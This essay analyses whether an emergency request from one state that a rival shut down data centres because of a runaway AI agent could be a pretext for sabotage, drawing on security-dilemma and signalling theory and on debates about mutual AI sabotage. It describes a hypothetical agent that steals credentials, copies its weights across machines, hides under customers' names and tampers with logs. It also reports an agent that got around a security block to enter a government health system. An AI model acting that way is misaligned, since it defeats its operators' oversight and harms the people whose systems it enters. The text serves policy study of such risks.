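# Suspicion that emergency AI warnings are a pretext for sabotage by rivals

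## What a shutdown request would ask, and three ways to read it

A shutdown request is one government's request that another switch off data centres or AI systems on its territory because of a loss-of-control emergency, in which an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. The government receiving the request has reason to hesitate, because its companies, universities and armed forces run AI on those machines, and the government asking may be its chief rival in AI. It may suspect that the safety warning is a pretext, sent to weaken any country that acts on it.

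This is an example of what political scientists call the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe because neither can see the other's intentions. An emergency AI shutdown and an act of sabotage would look much the same from outside. In both cases, a large part of a country's computing would shut down because a rival wanted it to.

### Why stopping an AI system can mean switching off a building

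A large AI model is stored as a very big file of numbers called weights. To use it, operators load the file onto specialised chips, thousands of which are housed together in a data centre. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a cloud account, so that it can carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one.

An engineer can normally stop an agent easily, by ending the program or canceling the passwords and access keys it was using. Loss of control begins when those measures fail. Suppose an agent has obtained an administrator's credentials and copied its weights, and the software that runs them, onto other machines. Ending one copy leaves the rest running, and any of those can start new ones. If the copies run under the names of ordinary customers, the engineers do not know which programs to end. If the agent can also alter the logs, they can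 no longer be sure what is happening in the building. Cutting the power is crude, but it works without anyone having to find each copy.

A power cut stops the running copies of the agent but leaves its files on the disks, so the agent may come back when the machines are restarted. A serious request would therefore be for a shutdown of hours or days, long enough for operators to search the storage, replace every credential and rebuild the systems from clean software. Operators could instead cut only the network links, which would halt the spread and keep the chips running but leave the agent active inside the site. Neither step would stop a copy that has already left the site.

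The same outage removes AI capacity, meaning the chips, data centres, models and services a country uses to develop and run AI. Training runs stop, though developers save their progress at intervals, so they mostly lose time. Because the outage can't be limited to a runaway agent, it also stops services that businesses have built on the models and anything else that shares the building, which may include hospital records or bank payments.

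### State A, State B and the 72 hours

In the example used throughout, State A tells State B that an AI agent is copying itself through B's three largest data centres, and asks B to shut down all three for 72 hours. The two states compete in AI. It is unclear whether a company in B, a company in A or someone else built the agent.

Assume, for illustration, that the three sites hold 40 per cent of B's AI capacity. In a three-day shutdown, B would lose the equivalent of about 29 hours of its whole national supply, or a third of one per cent of a year's. That would hurt, and it might endanger people who depend on the services, but it would hardly decide a technological race. So if the request is a trick, A probably hopes to gain something else, and a suspicious official in B would worry more about that than about the 72 hours. The outage might coincide with a military crisis. A's intelligence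 services might watch which of B's systems fail and where B moves its most important work. The shutdown might stretch to three weeks, or A might demand that its experts come in and inspect the machines before anyone restarts them.

B can read the message in three ways.

The warning may be true. In that case, the agent is there and A wants it stopped, perhaps because A's own networks are next. Refusing would then harm both states, and so would agreeing slowly, since the agent would keep copying itself while B's ministries consulted each other.

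The warning may be an honest mistake by A's officials. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (CCTV News, 2026) cites a September 2026 CNN report that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship on the high seas because an intelligence report identified its cargo as nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer rechecked the intelligence report and discovered that an analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. A warning about B's data centres could rest on a similarly mistaken report, or on harmless activity that looks suspicious, since a company rolling out a new model also copies a very large file onto thousands of machines in a short time.

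The request may also be a pretext for getting B to turn off its machines. In the simplest version, no agent exists. In a nastier version, A's own operatives plant one and then report it. B's engineers would find exactly what A had described and still be deceived. Technical confirmation therefore rules out an invented agent and an honest mistake, but not a planted agent.

Real governments have several motives at once, so there is also a mixed case in which the danger is real and A exploits it. A might ask B to shut down three data centres when one would do, or for 72 hours when 24 would be enough. It might delay the warning until the outage would hurt B most, or leave identical systems running at home. This case is the hardest for B, because the warning is true and A also gains from the shutdown. It suggests that B should look at the terms of the request as well as its truth. If A would accept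 a shorter outage, one site at a time, or a matching shutdown on its own territory, then less of the request serves only A's advantage, whatever A's motives were.

### What each side can see

The two governments would be looking at different evidence. A may hold secret intelligence, such as intercepted messages, a source inside a company, or records from a laboratory on its own soil that has noticed a model missing. A will not want to share this, because a detailed account of how it knows what is running in B's data centres would tell B which systems A has broken into, and B would secure them. The better A's evidence is, the more it may look to B like proof that A was running a hostile operation before any emergency.

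B, or more often the private firms that own the sites, holds the logs. B can measure power use and network traffic, question staff and remove disks from machines, none of which A can do from abroad. But the agent may have tampered with the logs, and a thorough search takes days. B's government may also depend on companies that have reason to report that all is well, because they would lose customers in an outage.

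A could share part of what it knows by giving B a digital fingerprint of the agent's files, a short code that B's engineers can search for without learning how A obtained it. A match would be good evidence that the agent exists. B would still have to find out who or what caused the incident, which is called attribution, and would want to know how A got the fingerprint.

### No such request on the public record

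No government is publicly known to have asked another to switch off data centres because an AI system was out of control. One may have done so in secret. The sender would have wanted to keep the request quiet to protect its sources, and the receiver to avoid admitting that it had lost control of the system.

The nearest public events did not involve one government asking another to shut down an AI system. In June 2026 an agent built by the American company OpenAI got into an Australian government health-data system. According to CCTV News, the agent had been gathering medical data, ran into a security block and worked out its own way around it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI attributed the event to an internal training and evaluation exercise and reported no evidence of access to individual patients' records.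 The company apologised in late September. An AI system from one country did enter another government's computers without authorisation, but the explanation came from a company, the two countries are allies, and neither account mentions a shutdown request between governments.

There are no cases of such a request, so nobody can count how often governments refuse true ones or obey false ones. The evidence has to come from studies of parts of the problem, each of which resembles the example only in some respects. Theory can show when a rational government should doubt a rival's request, given assumptions about what the rival wants. Historical warnings involve real governments under real pressure, but none concerned software that copies itself. Experiments can isolate the effect of attributing a proposal to an adversary, but survey participants have no intelligence service to consult and no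 data centres to lose. Incident investigations, crisis exercises and officials' public statements are closer to the subject, but much of what matters stays secret or is said for an audience.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the two countries agreed to establish an AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. That channel could be used to send a shutdown request.

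CCTV News traces the agreement to a 2023 summit in San Francisco, which led to a first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and to an agreement in principle when Donald Trump visited China in May 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that days before the Washington summit, the two sides also held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. AI incidents were thus added to the agenda of the same talks that deal with tariffs.

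Each government has published one sentence about the channel, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using the abbreviation for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese text uses "AI incidents". The two countries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to a Chinese statement that ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described as light on details. A runaway agent in a data centre with military customers might fall under either arrangement.

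Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel in the talks before the summit, gave the fullest public description of it on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he told an audience in New York that the two sides had agreed to a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In EconoTimes' account of his remarks, either government would use the channel to notify the other of a serious incident involving *its* models. This most naturally means that each side reports trouble with its own systems. Admitting such trouble to a rival is embarrassing, which gives the rival some reason to believe the report. State A's message fits this description only if the agent is A's. If the agent is B's, A is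 accusing B and asking it to bear the burden of responding, and nothing Bessent described clearly provides for that.

What would trigger the channel is also unsettled, at least in public. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted on the day of the announcement that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. On 17 November EconoTimes found the same gaps and could not establish who would staff the line or what either government should do after an alert. It is also uncertain whether the line is open. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society, a former Australian prime minister, had told CCTV News by early October that he understood it was already running, but in November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

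Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Yang and Wang's longer Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump named superintelligence as a field for cooperation. Neither account mentions the incident channel. Back in Washington the next day, Bessent spoke of an agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions.

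As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that the November dialogue took place. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described it on 24 November as set for that month. The governments may have met without announcing it, or they may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the dialogue.

Commentators compare the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The real hotline, as CCTV News points out, was an encrypted telegraph link, which Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis showed how badly they needed a quick, direct way to reach each other. A fast channel would help against an agent that copies itself by the hour, and an official one would also assure B that the message came from A's government. It would not help B settle the two questions that matter, whether the agent exists and what else A wants.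 In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that Washington and Beijing have not agreed which incidents call for an alert or what the government that receives one should do next, so one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

Americans and Chinese were already arguing over the motives behind AI warnings before the September summit. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent approved of those limits and called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, in the same interview in which he praised the military agreement.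 Chinese officials who received a shutdown request over the new channel would know that the government asking them to turn off their chips had just been trying to keep China from getting more.

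## Theory: why a defensive request can look like an attack

A government that has just cut its rival's supply of chips may still be telling the truth when it warns of a runaway agent. But the rival has to decide how to interpret the warning without being able to see the government's intentions. Political scientists have written about this problem since the early Cold War. They were writing about armies and navies, and some of their reasoning fits a shutdown request better than the rest.

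### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. He argued that because no authority stands above states, each gathers power to protect itself, and they can all end up less safe even if none of them wants conquest.

The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same trap at about the same time, but was gloomier. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion. In his account, fear keeps states from seeing each other's peaceful intentions even when both want to avoid war. In the running example, State A's officials would know why they had sent the warning, but State B's officials would know only that their main competitor wanted three data centres switched off by that night. State A's officials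 would be frightened and might see a demand for proof as stalling.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis asked when the dilemma gets worse and when it eases. One of his examples is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a fleet of that size could also raid any coast or cut off any country's trade, whatever Britain intended.

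Unlike a fleet, a shutdown request does nothing until B acts on it. But once B complies, the effect is much like a fleet's. B loses part of its AI capacity whether or not the agent exists, and A is safer if it does. The dilemma also applies in reverse, since a refusal that protects B from a trick may leave A exposed to the agent.

States are bad at allowing for this, as Jervis shows with an exchange from 1949. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told the Senate that any nation that thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. He assumed that others could see America's peaceful purpose, so anyone who objected must be planning an attack. Officials in A, knowing that their own warning is honest, could just as easily conclude from a refusal that B must be hiding the agent or running it.

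### What it would cost to be tricked

Jervis borrows a story from Rousseau. Hunters can eat well if they all stay at their posts and trap a stag, but any of them can leave to catch a rabbit, and then the rest get nothing. Everybody prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will go for the rabbit.

Suppose the agent in B's data centres is real. The best result for both states is that B shuts the sites down for three days and A leaves B alone during that time. B's worst result might be that A takes advantage of the shutdown. Jervis thinks the fear of cooperating and being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else.

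So B's suspicion should depend partly on how much a trick could hurt it. Jervis quotes Adam Smith's remark that there is "a great deal of ruin in a nation". A state that can absorb that much damage can trust a rival before knowing its intentions, while one that a single betrayal would destroy has to react to the first ambiguous sign. How much a trick could hurt B depends a good deal on how close the AI race is. Three days change very little if one state is two years ahead, but they might matter a lot if the two are level and moving fast.

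As one remedy, Jervis suggests breaking a large transaction into several small ones, so each side can check that the other has kept its word before risking more. B could shut one site for a day and watch what A does before shutting the next. That would suit a slow negotiation over missiles, but an AI agent that copies itself every hour would have time to move to the sites still running.

A shared danger may not overcome suspicion. When both sides regard a breakdown as the worst outcome, the stag hunt turns into the game of Chicken, and each side can try to exploit the other's fear. The more both governments fear a runaway agent, the more either can demand for its cooperation. A could add terms, expecting that B will not dare refuse, and B could hold out for relief from chip controls.

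### Telling attack from defence

Jervis sorts military situations into four possible worlds, according to whether attacking is easier than defending and whether an observer can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but both sides may find ways to be safe at once |
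| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives some warning | Doubly stable |

He thinks most of history belongs in the top right box. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left, because its leaders wrongly believed that whoever attacked first would win.

AI may belong in the top left as well. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a capable state could disrupt most advanced AI projects today, because data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a developer that stopped to fix these weaknesses would fall behind. The comparison with 1914 is loose, since disabling a data centre wins no territory. But if attack is that much easier than defence, B has reason to be nervous.

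A power cut looks the same to B whether A's motive is defensive or hostile, but A can choose what to ask for. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the back, so that they could not start a fight. Although Jervis remarks that this solution does not carry over to more common kinds of arms, it applies rather well to shutdown requests. If A asks B to search its disks for the agent's fingerprint, and searches its own at the same time, it is hard to see how the request could cripple either of them. Cutting one site's network links would disrupt B more. Turning off three buildings for 72 hours looks most like an attack, but a fast-moving emergency might leave time for nothing else.

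### The cybersecurity dilemma

Spying on computers makes this ambiguity worse. A state may break into a rival's networks purely for defense, to learn what the rival is planning, but to the rival the break-in looks the same as preparation for an attack. Ben Buchanan, an American scholar of cyber conflict, called this problem the cybersecurity dilemma in a 2017 book of that name.

To watch what happens inside a data centre, A's hackers need a hidden foothold and probably some stolen passwords. With that access, they may also be able to delete files or shut down machines. B's engineers might find the hackers and work out what they could do, but would not learn what A had told them to do.

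Suppose A reports the agent and B's engineers, searching for it, find A's spies instead. B should tighten its security, but the discovery is weak evidence that the agent does not exist, however damning it looks. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services hardly need an excuse to spy on rival AI projects, and that military cyber units routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. If so, B would probably find intruders from A whether the warning was true or false. If it was true, the spies may even have been its source.

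It does bear on the possibility that A planted the agent, because it shows that A had the access to do so.

### Reassure or stand firm

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two explanations of conflict. In the spiral model, both sides want only security but mistake each other's precautions for threats, so reassurance is sensible. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand and is looking for weakness, so the other is wise to stand firm.

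Either firmness or conciliation can be disastrous in the wrong situation. Jervis suggests that France may have fed hostility with Germany in the 1920s by demanding too much security. In the 1930s, the British mistakenly believed Hitler had limited grievances and tried to conciliate him.

An official in B who believed in the spiral model would want to shut down at least one data centre and invite A to help check it. A colleague who believed in the deterrence model would reply that this would show A an easy way to shut down B's AI industry, and that the next warning would come just before a war. Both would be reasoning correctly from different beliefs about what A wants, and theory can't establish which belief is right.

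B's officials also can't easily infer A's motive from its conduct. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, observes that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, as with the Soviet missiles in Cuba. At first glance, each superpower was only trying to keep the other in check. More recent research indicated that Khrushchev also wanted the missiles in order to put pressure on West Berlin, which is an offensive motive. But much of his concern about Berlin was itself defensive, because he wanted to shore up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. B's officials would have an evening to judge A's motive, without the decades and partial archives that historians have had to study Khrushchev's.

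### Is it safer to assume the worst?

"Offensive realists" find this too charitable. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, holds that no state can ever be sure that another has no offensive intentions, so a prudent state seeks as much power as it can get. On that view, B should presumably refuse.

Assuming the worst is a reasonable way to judge a rival's tanks, but it is not much help with a shutdown request, because B then has two worst cases. The request may be a rival's trick, or there may be an uncontrolled agent inside B's own infrastructure. Refusing protects B against the trick but leaves it exposed to the agent.

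Randall Schweller made a different objection in 1996, arguing that if the other side really is predatory, there is no security dilemma, only an aggressor and its target. This seems right, and Jervis accepts that a conciliatory state puts itself in danger if its opponent turns out to be aggressive. But B does not know whether A is predatory, and even a predatory A would have its own reasons to fear a runaway agent, so its warning could be true.

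Defensive realists such as Charles Glaser answer Mearsheimer by returning to Jervis's two questions. Glaser's article *The Security Dilemma Revisited* starts from the point that states always lack a world government, but how much this pushes them to compete varies. Depending on geography and weapons, a state that cares only about its own safety will sometimes do better by cooperating. If B can restart its sites quickly and A has agreed to switch off some of its own, refusing may be riskier than cooperating, even for a selfish B.

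### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

So far, B has had to guess whether anyone in A would want to cripple B's AI industry. Since 2025, some prominent Americans have publicly discussed doing so. They include Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the thesis that states will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

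Their argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that had it alone might develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and even find a way around its rivals' nuclear forces. Promises to use it peacefully would not reassure those rivals. They would rather wreck the project than live with the result, and they probably could, because it would depend on enormous, fragile installations. A state that understood this would hesitate to race ahead.

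Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next. A small lead might then grow into an unbeatable one. The state running the recursion might also lose control of it, because people would supervise very little of the work. They add that even that state's allies would have good reason to be alarmed.

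If B is running a recursion in its three data centres, that activity gives A both a selfish and an honest reason to want them switched off, which puts B in an awkward position.

A recursion also increases how much B would lose by complying. At the ordinary pace of research, losing 29 hours of national computing in the shutdown would hardly matter. But Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagining a decade's worth of research done in a year, or in a month. The same loss would set B back by 12 days of ordinary research at a decade per year, and by nearly five months at a decade per month. At the faster rate, the setback would be nearly a year if the whole recursion was running at those three sites.

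These sums make the crude assumption that research slows in proportion to the computing lost. For comparison, Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* puts China about six months behind the United States up to 2025. So a trick that would achieve little in ordinary times might decide the race during a recursion. Loss of control is also most likely during a recursion, so that is when B would most need to listen to a true warning.

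Hendrycks and colleagues describe a range of sabotage that escalates from spying and covert tampering to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and in the extreme case wider hostilities. The usual precedent for the covert forms is the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme. A fake safety warning is not among their proposals, but a suspicious official in B could easily imagine one near the mild end of the range, since it would need no malware and B's own staff would carry out the shutdown.

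The same paper proposes ways to make the standoff less dangerous. It recommends that states agree on which AI projects they would find intolerable and make clear how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. It also calls for data centres far from cities, ways of telling a dangerous project from ordinary commercial services, and inspections that AI systems would help to carry out. It further suggests a joint off-switch, which might suit a loss-of-control emergency better than the other proposals. B could more easily accept a shutdown under rules it had helped to write than one that a rival demanded at short notice.

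### What critics say about MAIM

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals can see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. He imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, and American analysts concluding that it is close to superintelligence. Washington would then sabotage a harmless project. It could also miss a real breakthrough, because progress can come from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in this way in January 2025.

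Arnold is writing about sabotage, but his point applies equally to warnings. If A's intelligence about B's data centres is this poor, a false alarm is more likely to be an honest mistake, so B should not assume that A lied just because it finds no agent.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that everybody recognises a nuclear launch, whereas AI improves in small steps, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. They add that the attacker may be hard to identify, and that sabotage might start the war it was meant to prevent, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

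In their September 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that much of this is a complaint about racing to superintelligence. They argue that states would spy poorly on each other and panic in any such race, with or without MAIM, and that agreed thresholds and inspections would at least help. They deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. They note that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody knows exactly how the United States would respond. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to react.

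The reply is fairly convincing on red lines but less so on poor visibility, because open threats of sabotage could worsen a problem that would exist anyway.

They also argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can prove who carried it out. That may be true, but if rivals expect anonymous sabotage from one another, B has more reason to wonder whether A planted the agent it is now reporting.

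In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later tried to put numbers on the debate, using a scenario in which the United States leads and China sabotages its AI development. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These figures are one analyst's judgement, but the scenario is a reminder that State B could be the United States, reading a warning from Beijing.

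Delaney also reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. All three are judging Beijing from outside. If Delaney is right, Chinese officials might be slower to suspect a MAIM-style plot, but they might also be slower to believe in a runaway agent and more likely to think an American warning was about trade.

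Other analysts would rather reduce the fear of sabotage than build a system around it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining mutual restraint and assurance with resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry better able to withstand disruption. By Jervis's reasoning, resilience would also make it safer to comply with a shutdown request, because a country with spare capacity elsewhere has less to lose if the warning is a trick. However, spare machines in many places would give an AI agent more places to hide.

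### From a motive to a lie

Talk of sabotage is some reason to distrust a warning from A. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents described it as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and "restrict the ambitions of rivals". An official in Beijing who read this could easily see a motive for an American shutdown request.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not speak for the American government, however, and they are partly forecasting what any great power would do. More importantly, a state's motive to lie is not evidence that it is lying. The state that most fears B's AI has the strongest reason to invent an emergency, but it also watches that AI most closely and so is the most likely to notice a real one.

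A fake emergency would also be an odd way to practise MAIM. Deterrence depends on the rival understanding what will happen and why, but if the trick worked, B would not learn which projects A will not tolerate. If B later found out, it would stop trusting the very communications that Hendrycks and Khoja want to build up. Even if A could disable the data centres itself, it might still prefer a fake request, despite the risk of putting B on its guard, because an attack would invite retaliation.

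B can at least check whether the supposed motive fits the target. If the three data centres are running a recursion, A has much to gain from shutting them down, though a real loss of control is also more likely there than anywhere else. If they mostly handle payrolls and online shops, A has little reason under MAIM to want them shut down. A suspicious official would then need another explanation for a false warning, such as a planned military move, and could look for signs that A is preparing one.

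## Theory: when disbelieving a warning is reasonable

A's motive to lie does not show that it is lying, so B needs another way to decide how much to trust what A says. Economists studied this kind of problem in the 1970s, when they asked how an honest seller could convince a buyer who knew that any seller would praise the goods. Political scientists later adapted their answers to diplomacy.

### What A's word alone is worth

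At first B has only A's message. This is cheap talk, a message the sender can send without giving anything up, so A could send it whether or not the agent exists. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it, which may be a lie. The receiver, who knows the sender can lie, then does something that affects them both.

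Crawford and Sobel found that such a message can still be informative, and that it is more informative the closer the two sides' interests are. But when their interests differ, the sender can credibly reveal only a range in which the truth lies.

*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024), from an MIT course, gives a textbook case that shows why. Suppose that only A knows how long the shutdown needs to be. Any length from zero to ten days is equally likely, and A always wants one day more than B would choose if it knew the facts. If B believed exact figures, A would add a day to each, and B would learn to subtract it. A can credibly tell B only whether the shutdown needs to be shorter or longer than three days. B then picks the middle of that range, either one and a half days or six and a half. When the shutdown needs to be exactly three days, A wants four, which is equally far from both, so A has no reason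 to misreport on either side of three days. If A wanted two and a half extra days or more, B could learn nothing from what A said.

An unsupported warning also gives B no information if B can only leave its data centres on or shut them off, and A wants them off whether or not the danger is real. This is the best theoretical reason for B to disregard such a warning. But disregarding it only means that B keeps the beliefs it held before the message came. An official who takes the message as proof of a plot is mistaken, because an honest A would have sent it too.

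A's interests are seldom that simple, since an AI agent loose in B's data centres may spread to A's. Wolitzky remarks that interests overlap more often than one might think. B has more reason to believe A's warning when A would gain less from a false alarm.

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) contrasts cheap talk with models in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In those models, silence suggests that the sender lacks good evidence, because a sender who had it would normally show it. B should be careful about drawing that conclusion here, since A may be withholding evidence to protect a spy.

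### Paying to be believed

A can also send a costly signal, an act that is easier for an honest sender than for a dishonest one and therefore carries information. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by paying up front, as when they mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that will embarrass them at home if they break it. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind, although he admits that this logic does not seem to hold in every real crisis.

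*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall due later whatever happens, while the sender pays reducible costs now and can recover them by keeping its word. State A could use all four kinds. It could turn off some of its data centres before asking B to do the same, or promise in public to compensate B if nobody finds an agent. It could also commit to funding a joint inspection team for several years, or leave a large deposit with a neutral government, to be returned once B's engineers confirm the warning. The costs would have to be large, since in Quek's experiments small costs made a sender more believable only when they were reducible.

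Whether having to make a sacrifice deters a liar depends on what the liar wants. If A's aim in lying would be to gain ground in the AI race, a matching shutdown at home would cancel most of the gain, so an A that offers one probably isn't lying for that reason. But if A is planning a military move during the outage, losing three days of its own computing is a small sacrifice. B therefore needs some idea of what A could gain by lying before it can judge whether A's sacrifice makes the warning more credible.

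Another important weakness of costly signals is that a government can be sincere and still be wrong. Fearon was writing about whether a state means what it says, and a government that has misread its own intelligence does mean it. A's officials might turn off half their country's AI capacity because of an analyst's error. Doing so would be good evidence that they were honest but very little evidence that an agent existed.

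Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why costly signals may be especially weak between AI rivals. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them, and identify two obstacles. First, power may shift so far that a sacrifice that looks large today becomes trivial compared with the potential gain. Second, a government's intentions can change, because new people take office or because the same people want more once they can get it.

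Concern for reputation may not be enough to make leaders keep their promises to rivals. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gained by it. Other countries usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the country that broke it, but they can do this only if they are still in a position to.

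Changing intentions are less of a worry for a 72-hour shutdown, because B mostly needs to know what A wants this week. What A could gain by cheating is a bigger worry, at least if B is running a recursion and a few lost days might decide the race. Patell and Guest also point out that rivals may doubt whether AI can deliver such a decisive advantage. If A expects to gain less by cheating, it doesn't have to give up as much to be believed.

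### Building trust before the emergency

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that two states that distrust each other can use costly signals to escape the security dilemma if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives a version of the model with numbers. A trustworthy state gets 2 points if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. An untrustworthy state gets 2 for exploiting the other and 1 if both cooperate, with the other payoffs unchanged, so it prefers to exploit a partner who cooperates. Neither state knows which kind the other is. If they meet only once, a trustworthy state should cooperate when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be trustworthy too.

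Suppose the two states meet twice, with less at stake the first time, and each puts the chance that the other is trustworthy at only 20 per cent. On these payoffs, good behaviour in the first round is convincing if that round is worth between 40 and 67 per cent of the second. Below 40 per cent, an untrustworthy state will also behave well, to set up a bigger betrayal later. Above 67 per cent, even a trustworthy state won't risk cooperating. If trust falls to 10 per cent, the first round has to be worth between 20 and 25 per cent of the second. The range shrinks further as trust falls, but it never quite disappears. Kydd concludes in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that states which really want only security can come to cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

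Yoder and Haynes's laboratory subjects cooperated less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust made cooperation harder.

Jervis recommended breaking a risky exchange into small steps, but in Kydd's model the steps can be too small to show whether a side is trustworthy. If A and B spend a year telling each other about trivial software faults, B learns little about whether to trust A, because an untrustworthy A would have done the same. B would learn more if A reported an embarrassing failure in one of its own military contractors' systems, or if both turned off a medium-sized data centre in a joint drill.

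Rivals would have to start cooperating before an emergency. If A sends B a shutdown request and the two have never cooperated on AI, they are playing the second round of Kydd's game without having played the first. In that model, B has little reason to agree unless it already trusts A or can check the warning.

Lasting mistrust can also be well founded. Kydd argues that most Western mistrust at the start of the Cold War was justified, because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy. If B's experience of A is similar, its suspicion may be correct.

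### A record of honesty

Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, suggests how words alone can be credible between adversaries. She treats diplomacy as cheap talk that continues indefinitely, with states facing a new situation each time. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to convince other governments for a while and is less likely to get what it wants. A government that expects to need credibility later therefore has a reason to be honest now, even if that sometimes means giving up a small advantage it could win by lying.

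This makes A's past warnings relevant to B, including those about ordinary cyberattacks or terrorism, because there is no record of shutdown requests to consult. It also gives A a reason not to waste its credibility on a trick that would gain it 29 hours of B's computing.

The argument depends on B finding out afterwards whether the warning was true. This is easy enough with a missile test, but if an agent deletes its own traces, B might search for weeks, find nothing and conclude that A had lied. An honest mistake could damage A's reputation almost as much as a lie, so A might wait until it was certain before passing on the next warning, by which time the agent would have spread. A government that thinks one successful deception will decide the race permanently also has little reason to protect its reputation.

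### Eighteen requests

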